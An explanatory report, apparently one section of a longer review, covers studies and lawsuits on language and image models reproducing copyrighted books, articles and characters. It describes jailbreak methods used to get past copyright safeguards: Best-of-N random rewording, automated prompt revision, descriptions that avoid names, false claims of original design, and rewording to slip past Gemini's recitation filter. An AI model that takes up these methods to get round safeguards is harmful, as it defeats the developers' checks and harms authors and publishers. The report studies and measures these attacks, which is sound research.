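HarmBench allows a more direct comparison between copyright and other limits, because Mazeika and colleagues used the same attacks and models for both. They had GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, then wrote 510 forbidden requests by hand. Of these, 200 are self-contained "standard" requests, 100 are "contextual" requests with background material, 100 ask for protected books or lyrics, and 110 include an image. They tested 18 attacks on 33 models.

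For most requests, a model judged whether the reply was a clear attempt to fulfill it. Code for a virus could count as a success even if it contained mistakes. The researchers did not think this standard would work for copyright, because an attempt to recite a novel is hard to distinguish from new writing in the same style. They therefore counted a copyright request as successful only if the reply contained the actual text.

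To check for this, they cut each original into overlapping chunks and compared them with chunks of the reply, using a technique called MinHash. It treats a chunk as a set of small pieces, turns each piece into a number and keeps the smallest number. If A and B are the sets of pieces in two chunks, the chance that both have the same smallest number is

|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of pieces they share divided by the number of different pieces in the two together. Repeating this with many ways of assigning the numbers gives an estimate of the overlap. If two chunks contain 100 different pieces between them and share 90, about 90% of the smallest numbers will match. The method therefore tolerates small differences in wording. It also allowed the researchers to publish the numbers without publishing the books.

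The table gives average success rates on the requests that Mazeika and colleagues reserved for the final test. The human-written prompts come from the collection by Shen and colleagues. TAP is an automated technique similar to PAIR, but it explores several branching lines of revision.

| Method | Standard requests | Contextual requests | Copyright requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 23.8% | 46.7% | 7.5% |
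| Human-written jailbreak prompts | 31.9% | 41.9% | 4.6% |
| TAP | 55.2% | 62.6% | 8.7% |

TAP more than doubled the success rate for standard requests but hardly changed it for copyright requests, and no other method did better on those. Human-written prompts made copying less likely, as they did for most of the models in SHIELD.

The low copyright rates do not imply strong safeguards. Zephyr 7B, an open-weight model whose makers had not trained it to avoid harmful output, answered 84.9% of the standard requests when asked directly but reproduced protected text for only 13.8% of the copyright ones. In most cases, it presumably could not recite the text. Mazeika and colleagues found no link between a model's size and its resistance to other jailbreaks, but the largest models copied more. Qwen's models with 7, 14 and 72 billion weights reproduced text for 2.5%, 10% and 25% of direct copyright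 requests.

OpenAI's models also showed a different pattern, which the averages obscure. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 reproduced protected text for 10% of direct requests, while the November version did so for none. With TAP, the November version's rate rose to 10%. GPT-4's rate for direct requests fell from 10% in June to 3.8% in November, but TAP raised the later version's rate to 12.5%. OpenAI had probably trained the later versions to refuse such requests without removing the text they had memorised. The evidence is limited because the final test had only about 80 copyright requests, so 10% is about eight requests.

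PAIR was much less effective in HarmBench than in SHIELD, with an average success rate of 7.7% on HarmBench's copyright requests. One possible reason is that the two studies guided its revisions differently. In HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues used feedback from another language model, while in SHIELD, Liu and colleagues used the number of words copied. An attack that aims to make the model agree may stop once the model writes an invented chapter instead of the real text.

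HarmBench is still influential. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) calls it especially valuable for repeated rounds of safety training, although such training can also inflate a model's later scores.

### A newer test on text

In *RECAP*, Duarte, Li and colleagues (2025) tested an automated method for getting a model to reproduce passages from more than 30 complete books. After the model attempts a passage, a second model compares the attempt with the original and identifies differences to guide the next attempt. If the first model refuses, a separate part of the program tries to jailbreak it.

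GPT-4.1's average ROUGE-L score for copyrighted text rose from 0.38 with a single attempt to 0.47 with the full method. Even the single-attempt score is far above the averages of about 0.03 to 0.14 for the models in SHIELD on direct requests for protected books. But the two studies used different books and prompts, so the gap does not measure how much more text newer models copy.

The rise to 0.47 cannot be credited to jailbreaking alone because it also includes the effect of the feedback. Feedback based on the original could also hint at the missing words, in which case some of the improvement would not come from memory. Duarte and colleagues also report that Claude 3.7 reproduced significant portions of famous copyrighted and public-domain books.

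### Protected characters and logos in images

*Automatic Jailbreaking of Text-to-Image Generative AI Systems for Copyright Infringement* describes a test of four image-generating services. Researchers collected pictures of protected products, logos, characters and artworks, apparently 20 of each, and asked the services to generate them by name. ChatGPT blocked 96.25% of these simple requests, Gemini 11.25%, Midjourney 6.25% and Copilot 5%. The paper's introduction still includes an older figure of 84% for ChatGPT.

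The researchers then used a program to write the requests. One model described the target picture, and another revised the description over five rounds. Descriptions scored higher for details that matched the picture and lower for names such as "Mickey Mouse". ChatGPT blocked 6.25% of the resulting requests, and Copilot blocked none.

For characters and artworks, ChatGPT blocked all the simple requests, 72.5% of the unrevised descriptions and 47.5% of the revised ones. It blocked only 7.5% when the researchers added instructions at the end, sometimes with a false claim that the user was designing something original. When they left out both these instructions and the penalty for names, ChatGPT blocked 72.5%, so its safeguards seem to have relied heavily on recognising names.

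Repeated attempts may explain part of the drop. The researchers counted an automated request as blocked only after several failed attempts, including two with altered wording. They do not say whether they gave the simple requests as many attempts.

The new program succeeded on the characters 95% of the time, while an earlier technique for producing harmful images, which replaces forbidden words with nonsense words, never did. Many different pictures can be violent, but a copy of a particular robot needs the right shape and colours. A detailed description supplies much of that information, so the image model may not need to have memorised any one picture. But this doesn't work for text, because no description of a chapter is enough for a model to work out its exact sentences.

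*Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026) examines the same weakness in newer systems, including OpenAI's GPT Image 1. It compares refusals of direct requests with refusals of indirect ones that use keywords or a 30-word description. The tests cover celebrities as well as characters and logos.

Deciding whether an image is a copy takes more judgement than matching words. In the ChatGPT experiment, 63 people compared the generated images with the originals, and the researchers report that 73.3% of the images were infringing by this measure. They acknowledge that the participants were not copyright experts and that a court might disagree. Participants were most likely to see infringement in the products and logos, which trade mark or design law may protect more clearly than copyright.

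## Extraction of whole books from commercial models

In the SHIELD experiments, the longest run of text that a jailbreak prompt extracted from a protected book was 169 words, less than a printed page. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 and published the results in January 2026 as *Extracting books from production language models*. They recovered nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but most of their other runs recovered a tenth of a book or less.

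### Earlier extraction from ChatGPT and Llama

Researchers already knew that language models could output long pieces of their training text. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025; first released in 2023) showed that an attacker could extract gigabytes of it from a range of models, including ChatGPT. The prompts for ChatGPT asked it to repeat a single word endlessly. Because these prompts were unrelated to the text that came out, an attacker couldn't choose which work to copy. The longest passage that ChatGPT reproduced exactly was slightly over 4,000 characters, or perhaps 700 words.

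OpenAI had not published ChatGPT's training data, so Nasr and colleagues compared the output with a large collection of text that the company had probably used. They counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens, about 38 words.

Researchers first extracted whole books from an open-weight model. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) examined how much of particular books such models had memorised. According to the abstract, as reposted on the website Private Law Theory, the largest models did not memorise most books, in whole or in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely, including *Harry Potter* and *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

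According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), a snippet from the opening of the Harry Potter novel was enough for Llama to generate a near-exact copy of all 304 pages. The first sentence of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* was enough to generate hundreds of near-verbatim pages of that book.

The Llama study required no jailbreak because the researchers used a version of the model without chat training, which continues whatever text it receives and has no trained refusals. Running the model themselves also let them use beam search, a method that keeps several possible continuations at each step and follows the most probable ones. Customers of a commercial service usually can't do this because they receive the generated text without the underlying probabilities. They may also face refusals and output filters. Ahmed and colleagues, who include three of the researchers from the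 Llama study, investigated whether long passages could still be extracted under those conditions.

### A probe and repeated requests

The four models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. Ahmed and colleagues chose thirteen books, mostly because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised much of their text. Eleven are still under copyright in the United States, and the other two, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, are in the public domain.

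In the first stage, a probe, the researchers gave the model the first part of a book's opening sentence or two and asked it to continue word for word. The probe succeeded if an unbroken run of words in the reply covered at least 60% of the part they had held back. If that part had 20 words, the model had to reproduce at least 12 of them in a row.

Gemini and Grok complied with this request. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used Best-of-N, a technique from Hughes and colleagues that makes random superficial changes to a request until one version works. The researchers allowed up to 10,000 attempts per book.

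In the second stage, the researchers repeatedly asked the model to continue without giving it any more of the book, so any further text had to come from the model. A run ended when the model refused, when it signalled the end of the book, or when the number of requests reached a limit, though server errors cut some runs short. The researchers then joined the replies in order and compared the result with the original.

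An attacker could follow this procedure without owning the book, since free previews often include the opening lines. RECAP, the method that Duarte and colleagues tested, requires the book's full text.

As a control, Ahmed and colleagues added a fourteenth book, Gareth Brown's novel *The Society of Unknowable Objects*. It came out digitally on 31 July 2025, about six months after the latest of the four models' training cut-offs. The probe failed on all four models, which suggests that a model could not pass it by guessing the end of a novel's opening sentence. The test stopped there, so the control did not check how the researchers' measure of copying would score a long invented text.

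### How near-verbatim recall works

Exact comparison is too strict for a whole book. A model that got 999 of every 1,000 words right would still make about 80 mistakes in an 80,000-word novel, and the longest common substring, the main measure in SHIELD, would record only the longest stretch between two of them. Ahmed and colleagues therefore devised a measure called near-verbatim recall, which tolerates small differences but ignores short matches. After removing trivial differences such as capital letters and styles of quotation mark, a program takes four steps:

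1. It finds the longest run of words that the book and the output share, then searches again in the text before and after that run. This gives a list of matching runs that appear in the same order in both texts.
2. It joins neighbouring runs if the gap between them is at most two words in each text and the two gaps differ by at most one word. It then drops any run shorter than 20 words.
3. It joins the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words, if the gaps differ by at most three, and drops anything shorter than 100 words.
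4. It adds up the matching words in the blocks that remain and divides the total by the length of the book.

As a formula,

near-verbatim recall = m / |B|,

where m is the number of matching words and |B| is the number of words in the book.

Suppose a book has 1,000 words, and the model's output shares runs of 60, 30, 45, 70 and 12 words with it. Two changed words separate the first two runs, so the program joins them into a block of 90, since words in the gaps don't count. It drops the 12-word run, which is not close to any other. Eight words separate the 90-word block from the 45-word run, so the next pass joins these into a block of 135. The program also drops the 70-word run, because it is too far away to join and too short to keep on its own. Recall is 135 / 1,000, or 13.5%, although the matching runs total 217 words.

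The minimum length matters because short matches can arise by chance or because the prompt supplied the words. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives the field's usual minimum as 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words. By a rough calculation, a model with a generous one-in-four chance of correctly predicting each next word of a novel it was not trained on would match five words in a row about once in 1,000 tries, and 37 in a row about once in 20 billion trillion.

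Cooper was criticising *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which studied models that its researchers had trained further on novels. Its highest estimates of how much of a book a model could reproduce, 85–90%, came from adding up matches as short as five words across many replies. Cooper had worked on the Llama study and the one by Ahmed and colleagues, and so was defending a rival way of measuring. But the objection is strong, because in 24 of the 243 results the study counted between 20% and 51% of a book as memorised even though no single reply matched its passage for more than 20 words in a row.

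Near-verbatim recall is more likely to understate extraction. The 70-word run in the example would meet the usual standard for extraction, yet it adds nothing to the score. A passage the model repeats counts only once, and one it reproduces out of order may not count at all. Allowing for small differences does recover some of what exact matching misses. A separate study of open-weight models, *How much more extraction risk do we find* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026), reports significantly more extraction when it includes near-verbatim matches.

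An attempt to extract *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1 provided an informal check on the measure. The model wrote about 4,000 words with the right characters and a similar plot, including a fight in the snow between a young knight and the icy creatures called the Others. The program matched at most 226 of those words to the novel, so close imitation doesn't seem to produce a high score. Such imitation may still matter legally, because copyright covers more than word-for-word copying.

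### Results for the first Harry Potter novel

The table gives the best-known results. The costs cover only the second stage, but the researchers describe the first as very cheap.

| Model | Jailbreak attempts before the probe succeeded | Near-verbatim recall | Longest matching block | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
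| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

An appendix to the paper gives slightly lower recall for this book (92.3%, 74.0%, 69.0% and 3.9%). The researchers don't explain the difference, but it is too small to change the overall result.

Claude's version was close to a readable copy, and all but about 2,400 of its roughly 78,000 words counted as matches. About a fifth of what Gemini and Grok wrote did not match. Some of this may be genuine passages that the models repeated or put in the wrong place, but a reader without the original would have trouble telling these from invented ones.

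GPT-4.1 reproduced about 3,200 words, marked the end of the first chapter and then refused to continue. The chapter break may have made a refusal more likely. Lyu and colleagues found that models tend to continue whatever is already in their replies, and a chapter break interrupts the passage. Ahmed and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Claude's run was expensive mainly because the model had to process the whole conversation again with every new request. It generated about 118,000 tokens but processed about 29 million. A reader could buy the novel for much less than $120, and Ahmed and colleagues quote the earlier Llama study's remark that "there are easier and more effective ways to pirate a book".

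The $2.44 for Gemini is misleadingly low because it covers only one run, after the researchers had found settings that worked. Trying various settings on this novel cost about $171 in total. Someone who already knew the right settings could avoid most of that expense, at least until Google changed the system.

### Results for the other books

The models reproduced far less of most books. The table gives near-verbatim recall for the other eleven books that passed the probe on at least one model.

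| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* (public domain) | 97.5% | Not run | 9.4% | 14.8% |
| *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | 95.5% | 3.6% | 5.9% | 9.6% |
| *Frankenstein* (public domain) | 94.3% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| *The Hobbit* | 70.2% | 2.0% | 5.2% | 7.2% |
| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 35.6% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 32.6% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
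| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 10.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 5.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| *Beloved* | 2.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0% |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 0.8% | Probe failed | 0% | 0% |
| *Catch-22* | 0.1% | Probe failed | 0.1% | 0% |

Counting those on the first Harry Potter novel, 34 of the 45 runs recovered 10% or less of the book. Claude produced eight of the 11 higher results. Gemini recovered more than three-quarters of one book but less than a tenth of each of the others.

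A small percentage of a long book can still be a lot of text. Grok's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* is about 3,700 words, longer than many short stories. Extraction can also be overestimated. The Decoder's *Researchers extract up to 96% of Harry Potter word-for-word* includes a chart for the same novel with a caption stating that GPT-4.1 and Gemini produced nearly all of it, when they produced almost none. The caption's writer probably thought the tall bars showed extracted words, but they show missing ones.

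An extraction with high recall isn't always a usable copy. Claude wrote about 167,000 words when reproducing *The Hobbit*, which has about 95,000. About 67,000 of those words matched the novel, and the other 100,000 were repetition, misplaced passages or text that isn't in the book. Even its version of *The Great Gatsby*, which had the highest recall in the study, repeated long passages.

The thirteenth book was *The Duchess War*, a 2012 historical romance by Courtney Milan. The probe failed on all four models. Gemini and Grok never refused at this stage, so they had probably not memorised the book's opening. The failure is harder to interpret for Claude and GPT-4.1, because their safeguards might have blocked the text.

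These thirteen books are a special sample. A famous novel can appear in the training data many times, as complete copies and as quotations in reviews, essays and fan sites, and this repetition makes memorisation more likely. Ahmed and colleagues also selected the books mostly from those that another model had memorised. The results therefore can't show how often extraction would succeed for books in general, and the researchers don't claim that they do.

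Fame alone doesn't predict well how much of a book a model will reproduce. *The Da Vinci Code* was one of the best-selling novels of its time, but Claude reproduced less than 1% of it. In *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, the updated Llama study, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) measured a much larger sample of 200 books in a range of open-weight models and report that the amount memorised also varies enormously. They argue that an average over random training text is of little use in copyright disputes, which concern particular works.

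### Why the results do not rank the models

Ahmed and colleagues explicitly decline to conclude that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had memorised the most or that GPT-4.1 had the best safeguards. They used different settings for each model, chosen to get as much text as possible, and they mostly report the single run that recovered the most. A fair ranking would require a much larger experiment under the same conditions for every model.

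The settings could make a large difference. The researchers tested nine combinations for Gemini on the first Harry Potter novel, then used the best one for every book. The 76.8% result therefore comes from the same book they used to tune the settings. Some of the other combinations recovered more of *The Great Gatsby*.

GPT-4.1's low scores are also weak evidence of how much it had memorised. In a further experiment, the researchers started again at each chapter, giving the model the chapter's first sentence and persisting after refusals. This recovered more text, so the model had memorised at least some text that the earlier attempts missed. Because this method required more of the original book, it is a better test of memorisation than of what an ordinary attacker could do.

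In an informal trial on the ChatGPT website, researchers obtained the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby*, which they could not reliably do through OpenAI's API. They suggest that ordinary users may see more leakage than their main results indicate. One public-domain book is weak evidence for that, but the result is a reason not to assume that a consumer product has stronger copyright safeguards than direct access to the model.

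The number of jailbreak attempts is also a poor measure of resistance. GPT-4.1 usually needed many more than Claude, but on *The Hobbit*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby* it needed about as many or fewer. Claude gave its best reply to the probe on the sixth attempt for six of the twelve books and on the 23rd for three others. The program could replay the same sequence of random changes, so a few altered instructions probably each worked on several books. If so, the simple retry formula would be wrong to treat attempts on different books as independent, and those instructions were closer to a universal jailbreak for book openings.

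Gemini complied with the probe, but in early trials a safeguard against reciting copyrighted material stopped its output partway through a book. The researchers then changed their settings and reworded their requests so that the run could continue. On a strict definition, wording chosen to get past a safeguard is a jailbreak prompt, even without role-play or a cipher, so the description of Gemini as not jailbroken needs qualification. The Decoder's statement that both models produced books "without resistance" is closer to the truth for Grok, which refused only once, partway through *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

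In early trials, Claude also refused during the second stage, but it never refused again after the researchers adjusted its settings. Whatever filters were active did not stop it from reproducing almost all of a protected novel in order, over hundreds of replies. Glukhov and colleagues' argument about mosaic prompts implies that a filter that checks each reply separately would have this weakness. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic had such a filter, or any filter for books, on the interface the researchers used.

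The study is therefore strongest as evidence that whole-book extraction was possible. Choosing the best run is legitimate for that purpose, because one near-complete copy of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is enough to show that Claude had memorised nearly all of the book. However, results from the best run are unsuitable for estimating how often an attacker would succeed.

### Disclosure and newer models

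Ahmed and colleagues told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI about their findings on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing them. All but xAI acknowledged the report. By 29 November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat product, but the researchers do not attribute this to their disclosure, and companies regularly retire old models. When the 90 days ended on 9 December, the procedure still worked on some of the four systems, though the researchers do not identify which.

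No published study seems to have repeated the procedure on the models that have since replaced these four. The closest work mostly covers the same generation. RECAP used GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1, all three after further training that ordinary chatbot users do not carry out.

Newer models may behave differently. Developers may have removed duplicate books from the training data, trained more effective refusals or added filters that track a whole conversation. They may also have trained larger models that memorise more. In September 2026 Cooper, who had worked on the studies of ChatGPT, Llama and the four commercial models, announced a break from starting new research in this area.

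## How often real conversations reproduce protected text

Ahmed and colleagues showed that a persistent attacker could recover whole books, but they did not measure how often ordinary users receive protected text. The best public evidence comes from lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York, in which experts for both sides searched millions of real conversations. Five news organisations, including The New York Times, file together as the News Plaintiffs. The Authors Guild is also suing, alongside authors including John Grisham and George R. R. Martin. According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), The Times, OpenAI and Microsoft presented their arguments to the judge in September 2026, each hoping for a favourable ruling before a possible trial.

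Most of the public figures come from the defendants' briefs, even the figures from searches by the plaintiffs' own experts. Redactions hide much of the plaintiffs' evidence. Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) has a section arguing that OpenAI's models reproduce the authors' books for users, but black bars cover nearly all of it. OpenAI contends that the authors have admitted that ChatGPT does not give users even excerpts. Outsiders can't tell from the public record which side is right.

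### Rates in the chat logs

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the news cases reports that its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles. He found 24 verbatim reproductions, a rate of 0.00012%, or about one in 830,000 conversations. OpenAI puts the rates found by the publishers' experts between 0.000002% and 0.00011%. It says the longest passages were 29 and 43 words.

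OpenAI's separate brief in the authors' case, also titled *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), covers 212 books. OpenAI's expert found 14 verbatim or near-verbatim passages in the 20 million conversations, and the authors' side found 31 in an overlapping set of 108 million. Microsoft's *Memorandum of Law In Support Of Motion For Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that the authors' expert, Shawn Shan, found 24 replies with 30 matching words in 8.2 million conversations with Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot.

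| Text searched for | Expert for | Conversations | Cases | Rate | Cases per billion conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Plaintiffs' articles | OpenAI | 20 million, ChatGPT | 24 | 0.00012% | 1,200 |
| The Times and Daily News group | Those publishers | Not given | Not given | 0.00011% | 1,100 |
| Ziff Davis | Ziff Davis | Not given | Not given | 0.00002% | 200 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | The Center | Not given | Not given | 0.000008% | 80 |
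| The Intercept | The Intercept | Not given | Not given | 0.000002% | 20 |
| Authors' books | OpenAI | 20 million, ChatGPT | 14 | 0.00007% | 700 |
| Authors' books | The authors | 108 million, ChatGPT | 31 | 0.00003% | 290 |
| Authors' books | The authors | 8.2 million, Copilot | 24 | 0.00029% | 2,900 |

The Intercept's rate can't come from the 20 million conversations alone, because 0.000002% of 20 million is less than half a conversation. Its expert presumably searched the larger set. Each publisher's rate also covers only its own articles. The Times's claims cover about six million articles, according to PPC Land, so its text should turn up more often than a small outlet's. These figures don't measure the copying of protected text in general, because the searches left out song lyrics, other newspapers and all but 212 books.

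OpenAI's rate for books is per conversation. The 20 million conversations contained 95 million replies, so the rate per reply is about 0.000015%. The Copilot rate is about ten times the authors' rate for ChatGPT. Copilot may have consulted web pages more often, but Microsoft doesn't discuss the difference in its brief.

All these rates are tiny, but ChatGPT is very widely used. At a rate of 0.00012%, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 reproductions of these publishers' articles. OpenAI says that over a billion people use its models. If each had one conversation a week and the rate stayed the same, there would be about 62,000 cases a year. A typical user would probably never see one. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 24 cases. Even if the sample were perfectly random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 770 to 1,790 per billion conversations.

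### What counted as a copy

The number of cases depends heavily on how long a match must be to count. Twelve of the 14 book passages that OpenAI's expert found had 32 words or fewer, while the other two had 67 and 122. Only those two would have met the minimum of about 37 words that Cooper describes as usual in research. A lower minimum would presumably have produced more cases.

OpenAI adds that none of the 14 passages made up more than 0.017% of a book. That figure seems to be a mistake, because 122 words would be 0.017% of a book more than 700,000 words long. At 0.17%, the book would be the length of an ordinary novel.

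A match with protected text doesn't prove memorisation, because the model could have copied the words from a web page it had just opened or from something the user had pasted in. OpenAI's expert examined 68 alleged reproductions of news articles, which the two sides had found across 108 million conversations, and concluded that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of them. This might mean that most of the users had named or quoted the article they wanted, but the source would also be obvious if the reply credited the newspaper.

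Searching for matching words also misses close paraphrases. The Times complains about detailed summaries as well as copies, and the rates above do not measure how common such summaries are.

### Tests designed to force copying

Both sides also tried to make the models reproduce the works. OpenAI's expert began with prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copying in over 68,000 replies. If the replies were independent, that result would still be compatible with a true copying rate of up to about one in 23,000 replies.

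The expert then used adversarial prompts on 19 articles, one from each outlet in the case. More than 9,400 prompts, roughly 500 per article, recovered 2.3% of the text on average. OpenAI describes these techniques as ones that "no ordinary user would conceive of". That may be true, but jailbreak writers are not ordinary users, and Hughes and colleagues allowed 10,000 attempts for each request, far more than the 500 used here.

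Experts for The Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis ran a much larger test. According to OpenAI, they used more than 250 million prompts, some of them on non-public models, and settings available only through the programming interface. They obtained partial copies of fewer than 2.6% of the works. Within those works, they recovered less than 4.4% of the text on average, which would be about 35 words of an 800-word article.

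Because the archives are so large, even these small percentages represent many articles. For The Times alone, 2.6% of six million articles would be more than 150,000. The percentage may also understate how much of their training data the models memorised. PPC Land reports that OpenAI argues there is no evidence of training on about 4.5 million of the 10.8 million articles in the case. If the test included those articles, failing to extract them is weak evidence against memorisation.

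The two results are hard to compare. Multiplying the publishers' two percentages gives an average of at most 0.11% across all the works they tested, about a twentieth of the 2.3% that OpenAI's expert recovered. The gap may be due to the number of prompts per article, since 250 million prompts spread over millions of articles would allow only a few dozen each. The experts may also have counted matches differently.

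Shan made about 5.3 million attempts to get models to reproduce text from books. Microsoft says he gave the models passages hundreds of words long and asked for what came next, and that fewer than 1% of the attempts produced a 30-word match. That could still be nearly 53,000 matches. The longest unbroken passage was 1,899 words from *A Game of Thrones*, which would fill about six printed pages, though OpenAI describes it as only 0.62% of the book and Microsoft calls the results "small amounts of text".

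Shan needed the books to write his prompts, so his test mainly measures memorisation. The authors also quote an OpenAI presentation as stating that the training objective made its models "want to regurgitate" their training text. That phrase loosely describes next-word prediction and doesn't indicate how often a finished product reproduces the text.

### Which conversations the experts could search

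OpenAI has an output filter that compares replies with selected passages from its training data. If the filter was running during the sampled conversations, a low rate of reproduced text would be partly due to the filter rather than the model. The publishers originally asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. They seem to say that OpenAI began using the filter after The Times sued in December 2023, although redactions hide the details. If the 20 million conversations cover the same two years, they probably include some from before the filter and some from after it.

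In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million older conversations. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), all predate the filter. Together with the original sample, they appear to make up the 108 million conversations mentioned in OpenAI's briefs.

The older conversations don't seem to contain many hidden copies. Even if all 31 of the book passages that the authors' side found came from these 88 million conversations, the rate would be about 0.00004%, below the 0.00007% that OpenAI's expert found in the original sample. The 68 alleged copies of news articles would give 0.00008%, below OpenAI's 0.00012%. This is only a rough check on the filter's effect, because the experts may have defined matches differently and the older models may have memorised less. OpenAI had also assembled the older logs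 for its own purposes, and had argued before the order that they were not representative.

The original sample also has problems. In a motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of conversations after The Times sued, and of continuing to do so after a May 2025 court order to preserve them. They say OpenAI replaced more than a million conversations in the sample because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They put the total at 10% of the sample, although the sum of the two figures is closer to 9%.

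Replacements on that scale could distort the rate, but copying would probably still be uncommon. If two million missing conversations had contained copies at ten times the rate of the rest, the sample would have had about 46 cases instead of 24, or just over two per million.

A more serious gap is that some conversations could never have been selected. The publishers say that OpenAI destroyed nearly all its API logs, as well as consumer chats that users had deleted or chosen not to save. People trying to get past a copyright limit might be more likely than most users to delete their chats or leave them unsaved. The sample therefore can't show what happened in those chats, or in the tools that other companies build on OpenAI's models.

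The publishers also argue that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had searched the web and read pages before answering. The 88 million older conversations can't supply more, since they contain no such searches.

### The fight over access and redactions

OpenAI (2025) objected to handing over the full sample, saying the order covered 20 million private user conversations, while the News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern a pretext. OpenAI had proposed to search the conversations itself and produce only those that involved the plaintiffs. The publishers' experts could not then have checked what the search missed. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld Wang's rejection of that proposal in January 2026.

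By then, OpenAI had produced a version with more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. Wang called it "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less heavily redacted version on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The News Plaintiffs say this version still hides some of their names and web addresses, which makes searching harder. These redactions may hinder searches for answers based on retrieved articles more than searches for word-for-word copies, which can match passages without a newspaper's name.

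The publishers also accuse OpenAI of misleading the court about its ability to search its logs. They say an internal project called Giraffe had already built tools to look for copied text, and that OpenAI had 78 million anonymised conversations by June 2023. OpenAI's findings from those tools are redacted. They could be especially useful because OpenAI had access to conversations it has since deleted.

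As a penalty, the publishers want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations. They also want him to rule that the logs contain "substantial and systematic" copying, or would have contained it if OpenAI had produced them properly. Such a ruling would settle the question for the lawsuit without anyone measuring how often copying happened. The publishers still want to use the sample themselves to show how the products work, but not as a representative set.

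OpenAI rejects these accusations. According to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026), OpenAI says the publishers have mischaracterised events and are complaining about routine practices in a heavily contested case. MLex reports the same defence under the headline *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*. The judge had not decided the motion when the parties filed their main briefs on 4 September 2026. According to PPC Land, the publishers therefore did not yet seek judgment against OpenAI over ChatGPT's replies.

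### Rare in use, possible under attack

The low rates in the logs don't conflict with the extraction of whole books. The chat logs measure what users received, while extraction experiments test what a model can produce for someone determined to get it. Leaving aside copies that nobody asked for, the rate in the logs is roughly

share of conversations that seek a text × share of those attempts that succeed.

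Neither side has published how many conversations sought the text of the publishers' articles. If one in 100,000 did, the sample of 20 million would contain 200 attempts, and 24 copies would mean a success rate of 12%. If one in 1,000 did, the success rate would be only 0.12%. The 24 copies could therefore reflect weak or strong safeguards, depending on how many people tested them.

Users probably make few requests for verbatim copies of protected text. OpenAI says that more than 95% of the Times articles in the case appeared before November 2015, and two-thirds before 1981. Few people are likely to want most of these articles word for word, and someone who wants a novel can buy it or borrow it from a library. In extraction experiments, by contrast, every prompt is designed to elicit a particular text.

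The models differ too. The lawsuits concern OpenAI models up to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, whereas Ahmed and colleagues got their most complete copies from Claude. The logs therefore can't show how often Claude's users received protected text or how OpenAI's newer models behave.

A rate per conversation also doesn't measure how much text was copied. If one user had extracted an entire novel in a single long chat, the count for books in OpenAI's sample would have risen from 14 to 15.

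## How courts treat text obtained through contrived prompts

Experts and lawyers deliberately extracted the longest copied passages in the American lawsuits. Developers argue that whoever wrote the prompts misused the model, and that nobody would read a book or a newspaper this way. Authors and publishers argue that a model could not have produced their text without storing it, however odd the prompt.

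The two sides are partly arguing about different copies. A developer copies a book when it collects training data and again when it trains a model. The trained weights may contain another copy, and the model makes one more if it outputs the text. Making any of these copies without permission is direct infringement, unless an exception such as fair use applies. A prompt can cause only the last copy, but the output may be evidence that the weights contain a copy.

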